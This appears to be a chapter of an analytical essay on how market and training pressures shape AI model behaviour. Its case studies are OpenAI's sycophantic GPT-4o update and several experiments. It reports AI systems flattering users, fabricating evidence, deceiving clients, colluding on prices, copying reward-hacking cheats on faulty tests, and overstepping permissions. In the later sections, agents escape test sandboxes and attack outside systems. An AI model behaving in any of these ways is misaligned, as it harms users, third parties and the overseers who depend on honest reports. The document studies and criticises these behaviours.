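*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives details missing from the post-mortem. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

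Return visits had become an important measure by then. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had an outside company track usage, which was controversial among colleagues who thought research mattered more. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

According to one member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team said that HH felt off and found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. But if the employees are right, some people at OpenAI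 knew fairly precisely what was wrong before the launch.

This complicates the simple model of breeding described earlier, in which selectors withdraw any harmful variant they notice. Here some selectors noticed, but the company released the variant anyway. The tone team had only an impression to offer against measurements of what users liked. The model should therefore use the chance that somebody notices a trait and can also stop the release, which may be much lower than the chance of noticing alone.

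### Why the public disagreed with the test

Outside the A/B test, many vocal users hated HH. It even saw potential in a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, a business plan that one user had put to it as a joke.

Participants in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they can mistake indiscriminate praise for a judgement of their own ideas. After the full release, people could compare replies and see that the model praised everyone. The average in a small test also barely changes if only 1% of users hate the new personality, but 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was five million people, enough to fill social media with complaints.

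Customers hardly had time to move to a rival in those few days, and ChatGPT kept growing, to 700 million weekly users by August. In the Price equation's terms, almost all of the change was therefore transmission. User approval shaped the successor through the reward signal and then helped OpenAI choose among the candidates. The rollback was also transmission, because OpenAI replaced the model before market selection had acted on it.

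The feedback that favoured flattery came quickly. A thumbs-up records a reaction to a single answer, and a return visit can follow within a day. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is sensible, but measuring long-term satisfaction takes longer than most release schedules allow.

### What the rollback left in place

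OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had meanwhile written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the company kept some of the flattery it had publicly criticized in order to keep those gains. A sycophancy test, such as the one Anthropic had developed in 2022, might have helped to separate the flattery from the gains.

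The worst reported harms can't all have come from HH, which was in general use for only a few days. Altman and other executives had received strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Through the spring and summer, some users spent many hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with them. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and killed himself in April. It had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, given him practical instructions.

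Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases make it plausible that the chatbot made some crises worse, but they can't show how often, because with hundreds of millions of users, many people will be talking to ChatGPT when they fall ill for other reasons. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't show what caused them.

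In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, return visits are a poor measure of benefit, because dependent users can return as often as satisfied ones.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

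In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. It removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, and users protested at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others complained that the change had broken their working routines, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Within three days of GPT-5's release, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it returned for paying customers.

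GPT-4o stayed for another six months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Supporters campaigned again, under the slogan #keep4o, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman.

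The 0.1% probably understates how much people liked GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez converts it to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times investigation put daily use in the hundreds of millions. More importantly, most users couldn't choose GPT-4o because only paying users had access to it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, who still had to select it in place of the default. Still, there is little sign that most users preferred GPT-4o. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by a small margin.

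Users' attachment protected GPT-4o for about half a year, as it protected the charming AI in Hendrycks's example. Some people loved the model's manner and campaigned for it, so GPT-4o didn't need to want anything for this to happen. Affection doesn't always protect a model. About 200 people held a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco that August, after Anthropic had shut it off. GPT-4o had far more supporters, including subscribers who could cancel.

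GPT-4o's manner also outlasted the model. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's enthusiasm. A trait can therefore have higher fitness than the model that made it popular. Some users also tried to make their own successors to GPT-4o. They set up versions through OpenAI's programming interface, where GPT-4o was still available, and used the original to train them.

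### Whether the later models flatter less

Outside tests suggest GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o for people in distress. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems and giving advice suited to the condition, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report both results, describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusions.

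These tests measure how a model treats people in a crisis, which is different from sycophancy. The evidence on everyday agreement is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear trend across companies after 2024, and Naveed and Fain found that the default GPT-5.4-mini held up much worse under pressure than the version told to put accuracy first. OpenAI seems to have reduced the most dangerous kind of validation but left much of the ordinary agreeableness.

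Even that correction met commercial resistance. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. Letting users pick a personality spares people who dislike flattery, but those most drawn to it can still choose the warmest setting.

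### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November, two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The complaints concern the model as a whole, not only the April update.

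California has since brought many of these cases together before one court in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases all claim GPT-4o is a defective product. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports about two dozen suits by July 2026 and says the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

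Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The suits also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to raise engagement and make users dependent. No employee quoted in the Times investigation says that anyone intended to build a model that flatters users, and both accounts of the April update are consistent with flattery being a by-product of rewarding user approval. The courts may still find OpenAI liable, since a product can be defective without anyone intending it. On December 1, 2026, the families were still in court in San Francisco over whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

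### Scandal or self-correction?

A critic can argue that OpenAI put engagement first. It released the version that brought people back, over the objections of its own specialists, and reversed course only after public ridicule. It then settled on another version that its chief executive had called too sycophantic. When a safer model proved less popular, managers set a target for more daily users.

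OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company withdrew HH within days, before any lawsuit, and published an unusually frank account of its mistake. It also released the less validating GPT-5 almost three weeks before the Raine family sued, so the lawsuit can't have prompted that change. And it eventually retired GPT-4o against the wishes of its most devoted customers.

Each side is right about a different degree of flattery. HH's flattery was absurd enough for users to notice and share, and HH lasted less than a week. GG's milder flattery was harder to notice and came with better coding, and GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months after the rollback. We would expect this pattern if public embarrassment caused much of the correction. The fast correction of HH is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI, or any other developer, would deal with a model that flatters people slightly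 too much.

OpenAI has promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The best evidence for the favourable reading would be an update that OpenAI held back because its testers didn't like it, even though users loved it.

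## What emerges when models are optimized to win customers?

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from rewarding user approval. Researchers can isolate this effect in experiments by rewarding a model for winning sales, votes or good ratings and comparing its behaviour before and after. In almost all of these experiments, other language models play the customers.

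Market pressure can work through training, which counts as transmission in the Price equation, or through selection among finished variants. Most published experiments involve training or some other redesign, including some described as evolution.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

One experiment anticipated OpenAI's problem by about five months. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking software returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the model told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another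 setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model gave sensible advice at first, but learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond this way, and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Harm this narrow is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user, and the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

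Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model switched to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

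The researchers designed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training does when some users reward such answers, but not how common those users are. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince raters that wrong answers are right.

### Sales, votes and likes

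In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete directly for an audience. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages. In the sales task, they had to buy one of the two products, so a bad pitch could lose a sale only to the other pitch.

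The study compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience chose and discards the losing message. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what audience members wrote about the messages. Throughout, the model was instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

GPT-4o then judged the messages by answering a question about each one, such as whether a campaign statement used charged populist language. For "disinformation", the question was whether a message introduced numbers that weren't in the source. By this standard, a post that changed an article's "at least 78" deaths to 80 counted as disinformation, but a false claim without a number did not. When people checked 20 messages for each question, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

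The table shows each gain next to the misbehaviour in the same run. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of choices.

| Task, model and method | Choices won | Misbehaviour | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misleading pitch | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misleading pitch | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
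| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented numbers | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Encouraging dangerous acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

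El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. These comparisons make the tradeoff look worse than it was, because the gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases from mostly low starting rates. For sales, winning 56.3% of choices instead of 50% is a relative increase of about 12.5%, close to the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

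The first two pairs of figures also combine results from different runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The 4.9-point gain in votes also came from Llama, but the figures for disinformation and populism came from Qwen, where the gain in votes was 2.4 points.

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand, and it may be noise. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. Two of the three readings were 2.54% both before and after training, and the rise comes almost entirely from one low reading for the untrained model. There is better evidence of a rise from a repeat with a different audience, defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, and all three readings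 after training were higher than all three before.

Populist language increased with both models, both methods and both audiences. The other results were less consistent. With the second audience, invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

Deception also explains little of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama won about 59 more sales per thousand than an even split would give, and wrote about three more misleading pitches. Even if all three won sales that honest pitches would have lost, the other 56 came from something else, presumably livelier writing. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half, but its sales barely changed. Misrepresentation here looks more like a by-product of training than a way to win sales, so a developer could probably remove it without losing many sales. On social media,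 however, Qwen won 75 more choices per thousand and wrote 31 more posts with invented numbers, so deception could account for up to two-fifths of that gain.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 49 pairs of pitches, one written before training and one after, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The simulation had predicted almost exactly that share, so simulated shoppers seem to predict fairly well which wording people like. But the participants never bought or received a product, so they had no chance to discover that a pitch was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize fabrications.

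### Penalizing fabrication

Models fabricated evidence far more often when they had to change a sceptic's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so anything else presented as evidence was fabricated. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported after each of three speeches how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor was rewarded only for the change in that likelihood, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

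Against a juror who started out 10% likely to convict, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six, and almost every trial then contained at least one. Against a juror who started at 50%, 73% of trials contained a fabricated claim after training. The trained models also fabricated more in tasks they hadn't practised, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Scepticism therefore doesn't protect customers who can't check what they hear, and may even push a seller to invent more.

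Logical arguments, like misrepresentation and pressure to change belief, were associated with large changes in the juror's view, and the reward didn't distinguish among them. Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, and the best one combined guidance on acceptable arguments, a few honest examples to train on, and a penalty for misaligned tactics. It gave the small models a balance between persuasiveness and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

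Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make its own arguments more honest, which is a little surprising because some of the fabrications came from ignorance. As training went on, the models' fabrications became easier to spot, but the models got worse at recognizing them.

Penalizing fabrication works only if someone can detect it, which is much easier in these trials than it would be for most products because the trials have a complete list of the evidence. Still, the result shows that persuasiveness doesn't have to come with fabrication. Developers who measure fabrication can reduce it if they are willing to give up some persuasive power.

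The models trained in these experiments are small by commercial standards, mostly with 4 to 8 billion weights. Williams and colleagues saw similar effects in a model with 27 billion. It isn't clear whether much larger models would behave better or worse. Leading commercial models receive far more safety training, but they are also better at working out what a customer wants to hear.

### Selection without training

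Pilgrim and colleagues ran the clearest test of selection alone, a simulated market in which only the system prompts evolve. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, each wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement got a rewritten version of a prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan around the rules. The model that rewrote the prompts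 didn't know the rules either.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
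| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money, although no rule favoured wrong answers. Prompts from the last rounds contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Even then, the average agent spent 160 units to earn 100, so selection mostly favoured agents that lost money more slowly.

The neutral runs measure the effect of rewriting without selection, which is the transmission term in the Price equation. Their rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but it suggests a mutation bias. When asked to vary a prompt, the rewriting model may tend to add requests for careful work.

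Because of this bias, up to half of the rise to 94% might have happened without selection. Half is probably too high, since the market with fines replaced fewer than one agent per round, so the bias had less opportunity to act. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection than it first appears, because it happened despite a drift in the opposite direction.

### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

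Biologists would call the fall in accuracy a correlated response. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Selection for short answers removed those steps and so reduced accuracy.

In 1983, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold described how to measure selection on several traits at once, using the equation

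$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}$ lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. $\beta$ lists the direct selection on each trait, or how strongly relative fitness depends on that trait when the others stay the same. The matrix $G$ contains the heritable variation in each trait and the heritable covariation between traits. If offspring copy their parents exactly, this is the selection term of the Price equation for several traits.

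Take token use as the first trait and accuracy as the second, and measure both in units that give them a variance of 1. Suppose that their covariance is 0.8, and that the market penalizes token use with a strength of 0.5 and ignores accuracy. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Accuracy falls four-fifths as fast as token use, even though buyers neither reward nor penalize it. To hold accuracy steady, buyers would have to reward it directly with a strength of 0.4. Token use would then fall by only 0.18 instead of 0.5, so they would lose most of the token savings.

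The equation is less reliable over many generations because $G$ changes. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which probably left less inherited variation for selection to act on.

In a real market, most buyers would notice if a calculator were wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more relevant to work that nobody checks, since most commercial AI systems charge for tokens or limit them. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a correlation that researchers already knew about. A developer who selects for sales, warmth or speed usually doesn't know which other traits correlate with them.

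### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A company can also have an agent review its performance and revise its own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile of its real skills, costs and delivery time. GPT-4o played the client and checked the bids against the profiles. After one session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. The paper calls this evolution, but it is redesign, because one agent revises its instructions once, with no selection among variants.

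Agents won far more contracts after the revision. With no instruction about deception, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6% to 48%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 8% to 44%. The paper attributes this to better deception, but 84–94% of bids, depending on the model, already contained a falsehood before the revision, compared with 90–98% afterwards. The falsehoods may have become more persuasive, but the agents may also have learned to address the client's requirements more directly.

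The starting win rates are also oddly low. Qwen's two bidders together won only 12% of contracts, although the client was told to pick one of the two. That makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

In another version, the researchers advised agents to win without lying. Gemini won every contract in the ten scenarios tested, but about 40% of the turns in these bids still contained a falsehood, so the test doesn't show how a truthful bidder would do. Strategies developed under advice to deceive transferred better to new contracts. Qwen won all of the new contracts with a strategy of this kind, compared with 67% using one developed under advice to be honest.

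The agents were advised to be honest because getting caught lying would ruin their reputation, but they had no reputation to lose in the simulation. In one scenario, a junior developer needed 21 days to build a website that the client wanted in 14. The developer could win the contract by falsely promising to meet the deadline, but a real client would discover the lie once the deadline passed.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an honest bidder wins a contract with probability $q$, and a false claim raises that to $q+\Delta$. A satisfied client brings future business worth $V$ times the present contract. With probability $d$, the client discovers the lie and takes that business elsewhere. Lying then pays only if

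$$d < \frac{\Delta}{q+\Delta}\cdot\frac{1+V}{V}$$

If a lie raises the chance of winning from 40% to 50%, and the future business $V$ is worth four contracts, lying stops being more profitable than honesty once clients discover a quarter of the lies. When $V$ is close to zero, lying is more profitable however often clients find out, unless they can also demand a refund or sue. The bidding experiment in effect sets $V$ to zero, so it exaggerates the advantage of lies that clients would soon discover, such as a false delivery date. It is a better guide to credence goods, where clients rarely discover lies.

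Reputation protects customers less when sellers coordinate their prices, because every seller may look equally expensive. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products in four simulated markets. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. After 30 rounds in each market, another model studied the records and revised a page of strategic advice that both agents used. It repeated this process until it had produced three versions.

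Even without advice, the agents charged more than the competitive price, which is the price two sellers would reach if each set its best price given the other's. The advice didn't significantly change total profit, but it made prices steadier and brought each agent's profit closer to what it would earn if the two firms were a monopoly (p = 0.03). The final version of the advice recommended, for instance, pricing clearly below the market leader and avoiding identical prices.

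Rival firms wouldn't normally share a strategy page, but they might in effect do so if they bought pricing agents from the same supplier. More importantly, the agents overcharged before anyone optimized them. Each agent served its owner well at customers' expense, so the firms would have no commercial reason to switch models.

### Cheating by imitation

Misbehaviour can also spread among agents without anyone retraining them, revising their instructions or replacing any of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated.

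Other agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The acceptance mark is like a sale to a customer who never checks the product, because it records success regardless of how the agent achieved it. Telling a lone agent that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to produce cheating in 30 of 68 cases.

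Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents within a few rounds. It reached 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

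The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Cheating can evolve in Lewontin's sense only if it persists from one job to the next, and the evidence for that is weak. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a permanent shared memory or the training data for a later model.

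## Does the market reward autonomy and control of resources?

Hendrycks predicts that competition will produce agents that seek money, access and influence, whereas an agent that cheats on a coding test breaks a rule but gains no lasting power. Many deployed agents already have some money, access and influence, but mostly because their owners gave it to them. Evidence that agents are gaining autonomy and resources therefore doesn't yet show that anything selects for agents that seek them.

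### Permission, resources and power

Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a business trip. If she lets it book without checking with her, she has delegated autonomy to it. Her credit card is a resource for the task. If the agent used the card to open its own account and kept that account after the trip, it would be seeking power, because the trip doesn't require such an account.

Many real cases are less clear. If the agent comes across a colleague's password and uses it to finish the booking, it has taken access that nobody gave it, but only to do what she asked. Exceeding permission for the sake of the task is called overstepping. Researchers at Anthropic also describe models acting on their own motivations against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Such a model isn't trying to do the job well.

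Buyers want agents that work autonomously because delegating tasks saves them time. They gain nothing when an agent opens a private account for itself, and they will delegate less to an agent they catch doing so. Demand for autonomy could therefore select against power-seeking.

It could also select for overstepping, because agents constantly run into obstacles. Some are faults, such as a broken link, and a good agent finds another way. Others are boundaries, such as a page the agent has no permission to open, and there it should stop or ask. If a fraction $f$ of tasks meet a fault and a fraction $b$ meet a boundary, and the agent gets past them with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it finishes a share

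$$C = 1 - f - b + pf + qb$$

With invented values of $f = 0.20$, $b = 0.05$ and $p = 0.8$, an agent that respects every boundary finishes 91% of its tasks, while one that gets past 60% of the boundaries finishes 94%. A buyer who counts only finished tasks will prefer the second agent.

Overstepping is less attractive to a buyer when it can hurt her. If a finished task is worth $v$ to her and overstepping costs her $L$ with probability $d$, she gains on average only when $v > dL$. For a $50 task and a $2,000 loss, the break-even probability is 2.5%. But when the loss falls on a stranger, $L$ is close to zero, so the buyer gains whether or not anyone finds out.

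Even a buyer who dislikes overstepping may get more of it if training for persistence raises $p$ and $q$ together. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers can teach a model to work around faults without also teaching it to bypass boundaries.

### What users hand over

Some of the most detailed public figures on AI autonomy come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

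The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle, and that they give more as they gain trust and try more ambitious work. Autonomy and usefulness did rise together among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

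New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Part of this gap may exist because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and watch for problems instead, although they may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

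This only partly fits Hendrycks's picture of owners who gradually stop checking. Some of the approvals that users gave up may not have been real checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The company built auto mode as a safer way to skip the prompts than turning them all off. Some of the demand for autonomy is therefore a demand for fewer interruptions, which is weak evidence of how far users trust the model.

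Developers are building for this demand. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and its OpenAI rival, Codex, that run agents in the background, on a schedule or in teams, so that people need to step in only when something fails. An Anthropic study reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Access is harder to measure than running time. Anthropic also examined almost a million single actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

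Humans were also involved in a smaller share of actions on complex goals (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), so people supervised agents least closely on work where the agents had the most room to overstep.

When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials or access 12% of the time and to get approval 11% of the time. A careful owner wants these stops, but each one delays the work. A model that found the credentials itself would stop less often and look more capable, unless someone checked how it got them.

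### What agents did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

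Some of these actions would benefit a customer more than others. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. No buyer would pay for that. But if a customer asks for data and the model gets it without paying the website's fee, the customer may never learn that there was a fee. The website's owner loses the money, and the customer has no reason to switch models.

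More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which models have to break into simulated systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

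Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

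From these descriptions, the agents seem to have been trying to complete or pass the exercise, which makes this an extreme case of overstepping. Power-seeking would be easier to infer if they had kept the access for a later purpose. The difference means little to the owners of the systems they entered, but it matters for predicting what the market will select, because buyers pay for a drive to finish the task.

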